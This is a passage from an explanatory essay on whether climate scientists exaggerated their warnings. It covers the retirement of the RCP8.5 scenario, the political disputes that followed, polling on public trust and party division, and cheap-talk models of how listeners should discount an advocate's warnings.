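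The IPCC, presumably the committee he meant, had made no such admission. It reviews published research and doesn't write scenarios. The scientists who wrote the new ones worked under CMIP, which belongs to the World Climate Research Programme. That programme is also a UN body, so the scenarios do have a UN connection, but the IPCC's comments on the draft carried no more weight than any other reviewer's. On 20 May the IPCC stated that it "does not own" the new scenarios or the ones in its last assessment, and it had no power to withdraw them.

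Whether RCP8.5 was "wrong" depends on how it was used. Hayhoe replied that scenarios are "what-if" pictures, not predictions, which is true of RCP8.5 as its designers described it. But some researchers had published papers that used it to predict what would happen without climate policy, and that prediction was wrong. Scientists who answer Trump only by saying that nobody ever predicted it leave those papers out.

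Both supporters and opponents of Trump wrongly attributed RCP8.5 to the IPCC. Fox News called it the IPCC's scenario. Media Matters, a left-wing group that monitors conservative news, wrote of "an IPCC climate scenario revision" in the title of its rebuttal.

Trump repeated the claim in a stronger form on 23 November 2026, after the UN's COP31 climate talks failed. He wrote that the IPCC had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" extreme climate science, and ended with "No more catastrophic predictions. GONE! GONE! GONE!" Chapman (2026), in *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'*, mocked the post for getting the basics wrong, then wrote that the IPCC had retired RCP8.5 in May.

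On 2 December, Yandell (2026) concluded in FactCheck.org's *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* that no such withdrawal had happened and that Trump was most likely distorting the same update again. By then Trump had extended the claim from one emissions scenario to catastrophic predictions in general.

### The amendment to the National Climate Assessment

The retirement of RCP8.5 also gave the US government grounds to propose amending the Fifth National Climate Assessment of 2023. The US Global Change Research Program, a White House office that coordinates federal climate research, proposed the amendment on 25 August 2026. The text is on the website of NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, and the notice is in the Federal Register at 91 FR 54893. *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (Frazin 2026) quotes the amendment's instruction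 that agencies should not treat the worst case as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant".

Most of that list is correct. Kopp wanted the amendment withdrawn. He agreed that the scenario is not expected or central, but he objected to including "policy-relevant" in the list, because a possible disaster can matter to policy without being likely.

The 2023 assessment never called RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 business as usual, so it had not made the mistake that the amendment corrects. Dessler counted 113 mentions of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 in the assessment, in 98 passages. It described the scenario as "very high" in 84 of those passages and as "high" in six, and gave no description in the other eight.

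Matthew Wielicki, the director of the research programme, made a better argument to the conservative Daily Wire. In *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real-World Policy*, Olohan quotes him as saying that in many chapters a lot of the statements about impacts, perhaps a majority, rely on the implausible scenarios. Labelling the scenario correctly doesn't answer that argument, since a planner may remember the damage figure and forget that it came from a very high emissions scenario. Nor does Dessler's count, which covers how the authors described the scenario, not how many findings depend on it. But Wielicki's claim that the IPCC had "admitted this" is false.

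The amendment is hard to see as a simple correction because of how the office handled it. The office allowed 15 days for comments on a 2,000-page assessment, limited each comment to 3,500 words and promised no replies. The proposal also doesn't identify who wrote or reviewed it, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). California and other states called the proposal arbitrary and therefore unlawful.

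The proposal also corrects only the high end of the range. In *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) noticed that it attaches no caveat to the assessment's most optimistic scenario. By Kopp's figures, that scenario is even less likely than the very high one. Someone who wanted to remove implausible futures from federal planning would have attached a caveat to both.

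### Exaggeration or habit

Van Vuuren told the Associated Press (2026) that RCP8.5 was not alarmism. Under Risbey's distinction between alarming and alarmist, he is right about the scenario itself, which was alarming but came with an accurate description. The papers that called it business as usual were alarmist.

Researchers would be exaggerating strategically only if they privately expected less warming than they published. The evidence points more towards habit and convenience. A scientist who wanted to know what warming would do to wheat could download ready-made results for RCP8.5, compare them with hundreds of earlier papers and see a large effect. Dessler concedes that studies of the obvious alternative, sensitive models with intermediate emissions, are still sparse. Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" was already customary, and it made a finding sound more important.

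That last advantage is a motive, and Wielicki says activists like the extreme scenarios because "they get a lot of media attention". Pielke thinks scientists defend RCP8.5 partly to save face. Neither shows that a particular researcher disbelieved the "business as usual" label. Still, habit has become a weaker excuse for using it. A crop scientist in 2013 could reasonably trust the colleagues who supplied the scenario, but one who wrote "business as usual" in 2022 was ignoring a prominent warning in *Nature*.

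Opponents would almost certainly have attacked climate science even without RCP8.5. The Trump administration halted work on the next National Climate Assessment in April 2025 and dismissed its authors. In January 2026, three months before van Vuuren's paper appeared, Trump announced that the United States would leave the IPCC, according to *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026). Officials attacked both the 2018 assessment, which used several scenarios, and the 2023 one, which described the highest scenario correctly.

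But the mislabelling made the attacks more persuasive. In 2018 Sanders could only assert that the extreme case was not based on facts, but by 2025 the White House could accurately cite climate scientists' own warnings about the mislabelling. The scientists could have prevented this only by not pointing out the error, and councils in places like coastal New Zealand would then have kept planning for a future that the scenario's own designers considered unlikely.

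## Climate opinion in the United States: lost trust and party division

Opponents of climate policy often say that overstated warnings have made the public trust climate scientists less. In 2014 researchers found that web searches for global warming were declining. Myron Ebell, who led climate work at a free-market think tank, blamed the decline on exaggeration. "Global warming alarmists have turned off the public by hyping their claims," he says in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Public interest in climate change declining, but unaffected by recent scandals*.

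Since 1997, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans whether the news generally exaggerates the seriousness of global warming, underestimates it or gets it right. The share who said it was exaggerated was 31% in 1997 and reached a record 48% in March 2010, according to Gallup's *Americans' Global Warming Concerns Continue to Drop* (2010). By March 2026 it was back down to 32%, as Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports.

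The question is about news coverage, so it measures trust in scientists only indirectly. Someone who read both the IPCC's 2018 report and the headline "12 years until we're doomed" could answer "exaggerated" and still trust the IPCC completely. Still, if overstated warnings had steadily worn out the public's patience, the share answering "exaggerated" should be well above its 1997 level by now.

The parties have moved apart, though. Gallup's figures for the share answering "exaggerated" include these:

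| March poll | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 59% | 33% | about 20% |
| 2009 | 66% | 44% | about 20% |
| 2026 | 71% | 30% | 3% |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats grew from about 39 points to 68. It grew even more on the question of whether humans are the main cause of warming. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought so, compared with 90% and 28% in 2026. Something that put everybody off would not easily explain this partisan sorting, but overstated warnings might still have put off Republicans in particular.

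The timing doesn't fit Ebell's explanation very well either. Newspaper coverage of global warming in North America peaked in 2007 and then fell by about two thirds, so the share of Americans answering "exaggerated" reached its record after people had begun to hear fewer warnings. In March 2019, five months after the "12 years" headlines, 42% of Americans said the news underestimated the problem, then the highest share Gallup had recorded. A delayed reaction could explain the rise after 2007, but the 2019 figure suggests that a burst of exaggerated headlines need not make the public as a whole more sceptical.

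### The emails and the glaciers

The winter of 2009 to 2010 is the closest thing to a natural test of how exaggeration affects public trust. Within about two months, Americans heard that climate scientists had been caught exaggerating, and the IPCC admitted to a false prediction.

In November 2009 somebody broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and posted more than 1,000 emails and other documents online. Critics called the affair "Climategate" and said the emails showed scientists altering results to make warming look worse, suppressing research they disagreed with, and conspiring to delete messages that people had a legal right to request. In the most notorious email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures inferred from certain tree rings, which had stopped matching the rising temperatures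 measured by thermometers.

The university asked Muir Russell, a former civil servant, to lead an inquiry, which published *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (2010). Russell said that the scientists' rigour and honesty were "not in doubt", but he criticised a "consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" (Associated Press, 2010). The inquiry also found that a graph Jones had supplied for a 1999 report was misleading because it didn't make clear that thermometer readings had replaced the awkward tree-ring data.

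Montford argued in *Climategate Inquiries* that the British investigations were hurried and not independent enough. He pointed out that the Royal Society had let the unit suggest papers for one panel to examine. That is a reasonable complaint about the process, but the US Environmental Protection Agency also investigated the charge that scientists had conspired to manipulate data and found nothing to support it.

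Unlike most people who allege strategic exaggeration, these critics could search a large collection of the scientists' private emails. The emails were a likely place to find evidence that the scientists expected much less warming than they published, but investigators instead found secretiveness and one misleading graph.

The IPCC did overstate how fast Himalayan glaciers would disappear. A paragraph in its 2007 report on the effects of climate change put the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" at "very high", as quoted by Space Daily. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) issued a statement about the error. According to a summary by IISD, a research institute, the IPCC conceded that the rate and date were poorly substantiated and that the drafters had not properly applied its standards of evidence, but stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers would lose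 mass faster during the century.

Some figures in Cook (2010), in *The IPCC's 2035 prediction about Himalayan glaciers*, show how large the error was. Glaciers in western China had lost 4.5% of their combined area in 50 years. Had they kept shrinking at that rate from 2007 to 2035, they would have lost:

4.5% × 28 / 50 ≈ 2.5%

Cook notes that the retreat was accelerating across much of the Tibetan plateau, and glacier area is only a rough guide to volume. Still, the glaciers would have had to melt about 40 times faster to disappear by the predicted date. In Risbey's terms, the prediction was alarmist. The IPCC blamed a lapse in checking, which explains how the paragraph was published but doesn't establish what its drafters believed.

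### Who lost trust, and for how long

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compares two national surveys, one from autumn 2008 and one that began on 24 December 2009. Over that period the share of Americans who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by 9 points, to 74%. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%.

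The second survey ended before the IPCC admitted its mistake, so it is mainly evidence about the emails. About a quarter of Americans had followed that story at least a little. Of these, 69% agreed that scientists had changed their results to make warming look worse, and 53% said the story had lowered their trust in climate scientists. As a share of all Americans:

0.25 × 0.53 ≈ 13%

That is large enough to account for the whole 9-point fall, but the two figures measure different things. Some people who said they had lost trust may have had very little to begin with, and so would already have been in the distrusting group in 2008. The surveys were also more than a year apart, so part of the fall could have come before anyone had seen the emails.

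Gallup's *Increased Number Think Global Warming Is "Exaggerated"* (2009) reports that the share saying "exaggerated" rose from 30% in 2006 to 41% in March 2009. So 11 points of the 18-point rise between 2006 and 2010 came at least eight months before the emails appeared. The emails and the glacier error can have caused at most the other seven points, and other causes may have contributed to those too.

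Among people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives and 9% of liberals said it had made them trust climate scientists less. A few liberals trusted scientists more. Leiserowitz and colleagues tested several possible predictors of lost trust together and found that the strongest was individualism, a worldview that values personal freedom and tends to oppose government intervention, followed by conservative ideology. They compare the emails to a Rorschach test because people saw in them what they were already inclined to see.

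By May 2011 trust had edged up to 76%, and belief that warming was happening had recovered half its loss, to 64%. A separate series by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, *Trust in Scientists*, shows no lasting damage. The share of Americans who put at least moderate trust in scientists' statements on the environment was 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020. It then fell to 67% in 2024, according to The Japan Times' *Geoengineering can save the planet* (2024), but that drop probably came too late to be an effect of the emails.

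Web searches followed a similar course. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reports that people searched for "global warming hoax" more in the year before the two controversies than in the year after. Sceptical bloggers became more interested in the emails as everyone else forgot them, according to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014), so anyone judging the damage from blogs would have greatly overestimated it.

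There is one hint that the false prediction did more harm than the emails among people who noticed it. In June 2010 the Stanford group found that about a third of Americans remembered hearing of the emails, while 9% said that the affair showed climate scientists should not be trusted. Only a quarter remembered hearing about mistakes in the IPCC's report, but 13% said that IPCC reports should not be trusted. If everyone who drew those conclusions had heard the news, that is:

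Emails: 9 / 33 ≈ 27%

IPCC mistakes: 13 / 25 = 52%

This evidence is weak. Distrusting a report is a milder judgement than distrusting scientists, and people who already disliked the IPCC were probably more likely to remember its mistakes. Most of those who remembered either story couldn't recall any details. But the result is what we would expect if people judge forecasters more by a wrong forecast than by a rude or careless email.

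### The recession and the weather

The recession is a rival explanation. US unemployment rose from 6.6% in October 2008 to 10%, and psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear pushes out an older one. This could well explain why fewer people called climate change a priority, but it is a weaker explanation for why they stopped believing in it. In March 2009, Gallup asked about eight environmental problems and found that concern had dropped significantly only for global warming. If the recession had displaced people's other worries, concern about the other problems should have dropped too.

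Jon Krosnick of Stanford suggested the weather as an explanation for the change in opinion. In Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that climategate has had limited impact*, he argues that people who don't trust climate scientists rely on what they can see, and that 2008 was a cooler year. This would explain why the change was concentrated among people who were already distrustful. The weather in 2009 fits less well, because the year was slightly warmer than the 20th-century average in the United States, and the cold, snowy December came months after opinion had begun to shift.

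Both causes were temporary. They may help explain the 2010 peak, but a recession that ended long ago can't explain why 71% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats say "exaggerated" today.

### Cues from politicians

Most people can't check climate science for themselves, so they look at which side their own politicians are on. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how voters who do this may adopt a view mechanically, with little regard for its accuracy. The usual explanation is that Republicans became sceptical because Republican leaders did.

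Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans were also reacting against Democrats, using "out-group cues", or signals from the other side, to decide what to reject. To test this, they combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986. They used software to measure news content over the same periods, including messages from each party's politicians, and looked at which kinds of content moved with scepticism. Scepticism moved with cues from party elites, especially Democrats, and this held among Republican voters.

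Two series can move together without one causing the other. For instance, Democrats may have spoken up most when a climate bill was before Congress, and Republicans may have been reacting to the bill. Merkley and Stecula got better evidence of cause from an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited online. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and reading something once in an experiment is a poor substitute for 20 years of news. Still, the two kinds of evidence are stronger together than either is alone.

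Many American conservatives doubt both climate change and evolution. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news is perhaps the strongest predictor of which conservatives doubt climate change, but does not predict which ones doubt evolution. That suggests conservatives learned their climate scepticism from political debate rather than from a general suspicion of science. This result alone is also consistent with Ebell's view, since conservatives who follow the news also hear more overstated warnings. Tesler's experiment and his comparisons of different periods and countries help to separate the two explanations, because he found that opinion changed with the ideological cues.

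### Organised doubt and unwelcome remedies

Many researchers blame campaigns by industry and conservative think tanks to cast doubt on the science. Merkley and Stecula reply that there is "relatively little evidence" that such misinformation reached the public directly to any significant degree. George Marshall, the founder of the charity Climate Outreach, disagrees in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*. He thinks oil companies and libertarian think tanks supplied the arguments, and that a confident performer with a good story will persuade people better than a nervous scientist with caveats.

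Both explanations may be right. A think tank can influence voters without reaching them directly if it persuades a senator they listen to. Organised doubt would then appear in Merkley and Stecula's data as a party cue, and their finding that few people heard the campaign directly would be weak evidence of how much it mattered.

People may also reject climate science because they dislike the policies that would follow from it. Oreskes and Conway argue in *Why Conservatives Have Turned Against Science* (2022) that conservative hostility to climate science grew out of hostility to regulation. The strong effect of individualism on who lost trust in 2009 fits this well. Highly educated Republicans are also more likely than less educated ones to think scientists exaggerate, perhaps because they better understand what policies would follow. But they also hear more cues, so this is weak evidence.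 The pollsters Moynihan, Langer and Craighill (2010) used ABC News data to examine whether people's views on policy could predict whether they said warming was happening, but warned that it is hard to work out which comes first.

Republicans' confidence in science generally has also fallen. Between January 2019 and March 2021, the share who thought science had a largely positive effect on society dropped from 70% to 54%, with no similar drop among Democrats. Overstated climate warnings probably did not cause such a sudden change, which coincided with the first year of the pandemic.

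### What would separate exaggeration from the other causes

Party cues are the best-supported explanation, but exaggeration could also contribute, because a single statement can be both a party cue and an exaggeration. When a prominent Democrat says the world has 12 years left, a Republican who becomes more sceptical might be reacting to the speaker's party or to the claim. Researchers can't distinguish these reactions by counting Democratic messages in the news.

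An experiment could separate the effect of exaggeration from the effect of the speaker's party. Researchers would vary the party and the accuracy of the warning independently, tell everyone afterwards what the evidence supported, and then ask how far they trusted climate scientists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of Republicans trust scientists after an accurate warning from someone with no party, 50% after the same warning from a Democrat, and 45% after an overstated warning from a Democrat. The party cue would then have lowered trust by 10 points and the exaggeration by another five. *Doomsday messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* (Medical Xpress, 2010) reports that one team of psychologists tried to explain Gallup's 48% figure by testing whether dire messages backfire, but a dire message isn't necessarily an overstated one.

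Outside the laboratory, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after a well-known forecast failed, and compare those who had heard the forecast with those who hadn't. Ideally they would start before the parties took sides on the issue. That is no longer possible for climate change but may be for AI. *An attack on science?* shows that part of this is feasible. It followed a representative sample of Americans over time and found that trust in scientists linked the news people used to their views on global warming. But it didn't measure whether the warnings they heard were accurate.

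Comparing countries would also help separate the effect of the IPCC's error from that of party politics, because the false date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers was the same everywhere but politicians' messages about climate change varied. If trust had fallen as much among conservatives in countries where the parties agreed about climate change as in the United States, the error would be a plausible cause.

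None of the 2009 and 2010 studies made these comparisons. The only evidence that exaggeration itself reduced trust is therefore the Stanford group's 13% and people's own accounts of why they lost trust. This evidence is consistent with a small effect, concentrated among people who were already sceptical, but it can't establish that the effect was small.

Gallup's 2026 poll took place in March, a month before scientists replaced RCP8.5 and two months before Trump told Americans that the UN had admitted its projections were wrong. If more Republicans say "exaggerated" in March 2027, the poll won't show whether they learned that some researchers had presented an extreme scenario as the expected one or simply heard it from Trump.

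## How much a listener should discount an advocate's warning

Polls that measure the fall in trust in climate scientists can't show how large it should have been. A listener who hears a warning from someone with a reason to exaggerate has to decide how much to discount it. Economists have studied this kind of discounting since the early 1980s as part of the theory of cheap talk, meaning claims that a speaker can make at no expense and a listener can't check.

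Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who applies to a company with one demanding job and one undemanding job. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

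Most advocates want the public to worry more about large dangers than about small ones, but also to worry somewhat more than the facts justify. Listeners can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the advocate can allow for it. Suppose they know that she wants them to believe a figure 2 percentage points above the truth. If they subtract 2 points from her figure, she can add 4, and if they subtract 4, she can add 6.

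### What a biased speaker can still convey

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that a biased speaker can still be believed if she speaks only in rough terms. Suppose a listener thinks the risk of a disaster is between 0 and 20%, with every value equally likely. The advocate knows the true figure and wants the listener to believe it is 2 points higher. She can credibly say "low" or "high" if both of them understand the dividing line to be 6%.

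A listener who hears "low" expects a risk of 3%, the midpoint of 0 and 6. One who hears "high" expects 13%, the midpoint of 6 and 20. If the true risk is exactly 6%, the advocate wants the listener to believe 8%, which is equally far from 3% and 13%. If the true risk is below 6%, "low" brings the listener's estimate closer to the one she wants, and if it is above 6%, "high" does. She has no reason to lie, because saying "high" when the risk is below 6% would raise the listener's estimate too far.

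The listener loses a lot of detail, since risks of 7% and 19% both come across as 13%. A stronger bias makes this worse. If the advocate wants the listener's estimate to be 5 points too high, the dividing line drops to zero and the advocate can't credibly convey anything about the size of the risk.

Even an unselfish speaker can have this problem. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, apply the theory to a climate expert who wants only to make everyone better off. Each country considers only the damage its emissions do to itself, while the expert counts the damage to all of them. The expert therefore wants each country to act as if its own losses were much larger, and the countries know this. If the worst damage thought possible is 20 times the mildest, 20 identical countries are enough to make the expert's warnings useless.

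Colo and Pommey believe that real experts tell the truth and that audiences ignore them anyway. Their result is probably too bleak, because it assumes that nobody can check the expert's evidence and that the expert would lie freely for the common good. But it explains how people could reasonably discount a scientist who has no grant or party to protect. They also cite experiments by Lupia in which party no longer helped predict whom people believed once he controlled for whether listeners thought the speaker was an expert and shared their interests. Some of what looks like a reaction to party may therefore be discounting.

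### How inflators hurt honest speakers

Listeners usually hear from a mixture of honest and dishonest advocates. Suppose the true risk is either 2% or 20%, and a listener thinks these equally likely before anyone speaks. Advocates know the true risk. Honest ones report it, while inflators always say 20%. Half of advocates are inflators, and the listener knows this but can't tell which ones.

In 100 such cases, with one advocate speaking in each:

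- The risk is 20% in 50 cases, and all 50 advocates say so.
- The risk is 2% in the other 50. The 25 honest advocates say 2%, and the 25 inflators say 20%.

The listener hears "20%" 75 times, and it is true in 50 of them, or two-thirds. On hearing it, the listener should believe that the risk is:

(2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 2%) = 14%

If all advocates inflate, the listener hears "20%" in all 100 cases, and it is true in half of them:

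(1/2 × 20%) + (1/2 × 2%) = 11%

The listener would have guessed 11% without hearing anyone, so the warnings have become worthless.

When some advocates exaggerate, listeners discount honest warnings too. If half of advocates inflate, one who truthfully reports a 20% risk persuades the listener of only 14%. If precautions are justified only for risks above 15%, the listener will take none against a real 20% risk. An advocate who inflates a 2% risk to 20% also persuades the listener of 14%, but only because honest advocates make reports of 20% usually true.

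Advocates who exaggerate leave this listener's average level of worry unchanged. The listener puts the risk at 14% in 75 cases and 2% in 25, which averages 11%, the same as if every advocate were honest. Exaggeration still does harm, because it makes the listener worry too much about small risks and too little about large ones.

A listener can also discount too much. In the example, the listener should still put the probability at 11% even when every advocate inflates. A known exaggerator would give the same warning whether the danger was large or small, so it is a mistake to lower one's estimate after hearing it.

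Listeners would also be wrong to stop investigating. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes a "reputation trap" in which scientists avoid a subject because they fear being associated with the people who study it. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), he argues that this is dangerous when the subject is a possible catastrophe, because dismissing a true warning can do so much harm. He acknowledges that most fringe ideas turn out to be wrong, so someone still has to choose which ones to check.

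### When honest speakers go quiet

Inflators also damage the reputations of honest people who issue warnings. Of the 75 advocates who say "20%" in the example, 50 are inflators, so an honest advocate who says it lowers the listener's confidence in her honesty from one-half to one-third. She would have proved her honesty by saying "2%".

Surprisingly, even a disaster would not fully restore her reputation. Among the 75 cases, the 25 honest advocates can expect 5 disasters to follow their warnings (20% of 25). The 50 inflators can expect 5.5, because half of them are warning of a real 20% risk and half of a 2% risk. If a disaster happens, the probability that the person who warned of it was honest is:

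5 / (5 + 5.5) ≈ 48%

That is still slightly below the 50% she started with. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, found a similar result in a model where an adviser shares the listener's goals but the listener suspects her of bias. Giving the advice that a biased adviser would give always lowers her reputation, even if the advice proves correct. If she cares enough about being heard on later questions, she may withhold a true warning, and in the extreme case the listener learns nothing from her.

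A scientist who fears being mistaken for an alarmist has a reason to understate a danger, whatever the norms of science are. That fear could partly explain the restraint that Brysse and colleagues attributed to those norms.

### Building credibility and spending it

Inflators in the example never say "2%", so a listener who has heard an advocate say it once should fully believe her the next time she says "20%". That gives a patient inflator a reason to start with a few honest low figures. Sobel (1985) studied this kind of strategy in *A Theory of Credibility*, where an adviser whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and sometimes then benefits from exploiting that reputation. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), models of this kind typically predict that the adviser will build trust early on, then exploit and destroy it.

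An adviser's good track record is less reassuring when the stakes are unusually high, because she then has the most to gain from exaggerating at the risk of her reputation. An advocate who expects human extinction within a few years has little reason to protect her future credibility. But an honest advocate with the same belief also has good reason to speak up. In the last round of Morris's model, when nobody has a future reputation to protect, the honest adviser says what she thinks and the biased one exaggerates.

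An exaggerator loses her reputation only if somebody notices. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to financial advisers whose private information is unreliable. Investors who receive a bad tip can't be sure whether it was a lie or an honest mistake, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

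### Why exaggeration can become customary

Lying usually has some downside for the speaker. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, assumes such a downside, which could be a penalty if someone finds out, the effort of faking evidence, or a bad conscience. It grows faster as the lie gets bigger. Almost all speakers in the model still exaggerate, but listeners expect this and correct for it, so the speakers don't fool them on average.

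Speakers keep exaggerating because listeners would correct a truthful statement too. Suppose advocates customarily double every risk, so listeners halve what they hear. An honest advocate who says 10% will leave her audience believing 5%, so she has to say 20% to be understood. She suffers the consequences of lying, and her only gain is avoiding a misunderstanding.

When advocates customarily exaggerate, listeners can correct a claim about a 5% risk more accurately than one about a 60% risk, because nobody can claim more than 100%. If every advocate doubles their estimate, one who believes 50% and one who believes 90% will both say 100%, and listeners can't tell them apart. Kartik finds the same bunching at the top whenever there is a highest possible claim.

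Speakers exaggerate less when lying has worse consequences for them. Kartik's example is stock analysts, who tend to recommend a company's shares too favorably when their firm has an underwriting relationship with it. They can be expected to exaggerate less the more their pay depends on accuracy. Kartik also notes that people in experiments often convey more information than cheap-talk theory predicts, which is a reason not to assume that every speaker with a stake in the outcome exaggerates.

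### What a listener learns when nothing happens

A listener can also judge a warner by results. Suppose the listener gives even odds to two possibilities, that the warner's figure is right and that the true risk is only 1%. The warner says there is a 10% chance of disaster this year, and the year passes without one. Such a year had a 90% chance if the warner was right and a 99% chance if the risk was 1%. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief in the warner's figure becomes:

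(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

It has fallen by only 2 points, from 50%. If the warner had said 90%, it would have fallen much further:

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 9%

If an advocate warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe within a year and the year passes quietly, people who mock her have learned almost nothing about whether her estimate was right. They also can't tell whether she was sincere or privately believed 1% and multiplied it by ten. If she had said 90%, she would lose most of her credibility, whether she had lied or made an honest mistake.

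Repeating a modest warning adds to the cost. If the warner gives a 10% chance every year and ten years pass quietly, belief in her figure falls to 28%, assuming that each year's risk is independent of the others:

0.90¹⁰ / (0.90¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 28%

After 24 quiet years it is down to 9%, where a single failed 90% warning would have left it.

A deadline sets when a listener can check a warning. A forecast of a 90% chance of disaster within five years is severely tested after five years, but a forecast with no date never faces such a test. If an advocate spreads the 90% evenly over a century, only 9 percentage points fall in the first decade, so a decade without disaster is weak evidence against her forecast. An advocate who names a near date risks her reputation, so a near date is some evidence that she is sincere, and stronger evidence than a distant one.

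Sometimes a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen because people heeded the warning. Suppose an advocate puts the risk for the year at 90%, the alternative estimate is 1%, and precautions cut the risk by nine-tenths, to 9% or 0.1%. A listener who started with 50% confidence in the advocate's figure should still have 48% after a year without a catastrophe. But any advocate whose prediction fails can claim that the warning worked, so the listener needs separate evidence that people took precautions and that these reduced the danger.

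A further problem with warnings of human extinction is that nobody would be left to record a correct one, as Rode noted about the climate forecasts he collected. If each of 100 planets had an advocate who correctly warned of a 10% chance of extinction this century, everyone would die on about 10 of them. People on the other 90 would look back on a prediction that seemed to have failed, even though the advocates were perfectly calibrated.

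We should therefore expect to find a list of failed extinction warnings even if the people who made them were good forecasters. Survival is still some evidence, because if the correct figure had been 90%, only about 10 of the 100 planets would have survivors. Philosophers disagree, though, about how much survivors can infer from their own survival. In practice, people who warn of extinction can only lose credibility through events, unless they also forecast smaller disasters, as in Tetlock's project.

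### Listeners who behave differently

All these calculations assume that the listener understands probability and knows roughly how common exaggeration is. Experiments show how people actually respond, but the theory can show how much the results depend on this assumption.

Some listeners believe whatever they hear. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) considers a speaker who addresses a mix of credulous and sophisticated listeners and cares about their average response. Suppose the true risk is 10%, half the audience is credulous, and an advocate wants the average belief to be 15%. She says 20%. The credulous half believes her, the sophisticated half knows how much she exaggerates and infers that the risk is 10%, and the average belief is 15%.

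Exaggeration works in this case, but the advocate needs more of it as the audience becomes less credulous. If one person in five is credulous, she has to say 35%. If only one in twenty is, she would have to say 110%, which is impossible. Exaggeration also hurts an honest newcomer, because when advocates customarily add 10 points, sophisticated listeners will take an honest 10% to mean zero.

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found that the presence of credulous listeners can make communication more precise than it would be with a fully strategic audience. If an advocate exaggerates too much, credulous listeners will overreact even by her own standards, so she has a reason to limit her exaggeration.

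The more an advocate exaggerates the probability of a catastrophe, the sooner credulous listeners stop believing her. If the true probability is 1% a year, she says 10%, and listeners start out thinking the two figures equally likely, it takes about seven years without a catastrophe before they think 1% twice as likely as 10%. If she says 90%, she loses most of her credibility after one year without a catastrophe.

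Exaggeration might do some good, because countries that understand climate damage may still leave others to pay for preventing it. In *Information Manipulation and Climate Agreements* (2014), Hong and Zhao found that exaggerated media reports of the damage can persuade more countries to join a treaty, which makes the world better off. But countries that expect exaggeration will also discount true reports of severe damage, so the overall effect is ambiguous. Sceptical media presented the paper as academic approval of lying. In *Media bias and the climate issue* (2014), Hong and Zhao objected that explaining why media exaggerate doesn't justify it.

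Other listeners may hear "10%" as "it will happen". An advocate then gains nothing by raising her honest estimate from 10% to 20%, because they are already as alarmed as they can be. Mishearing her this way also makes a quiet year far more damaging to her credibility. If listeners remember her 10% as 99%, one quiet year reduces their belief in her from 50% to 1%, when it should have fallen only to 48%. Exaggeration helps her only if her honest estimate is so low that they would have heard it as "it won't happen", and then only until the deadline. An honest advocate can protect herself somewhat by saying in advance that she expects a quiet year.

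Exaggeration is most tempting when people notice only the loudest claims, since an honest advocate may then reach nobody. The first person to exaggerate gets the attention, but the advantage lasts only until others match it. The audience also ends up with a distorted sample. Suppose the risk is again either 2% or 20%, only one advocate in ten is an inflator, and ten advocates comment on each risk. When the truth is 2%, the chance that at least one of them says 20% is:

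1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Of ten advocates, nine are honest. A listener who hears "20%" from one of the ten at random should believe about 18%, but a listener who hears only the loudest should believe about 13%.

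## Experiments on alarming messages, stated confidence and trust

Real listeners may not discount warnings as the models assume. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how audiences respond, usually by randomly assigning people to groups, giving each group a different version of a message, and asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the message.

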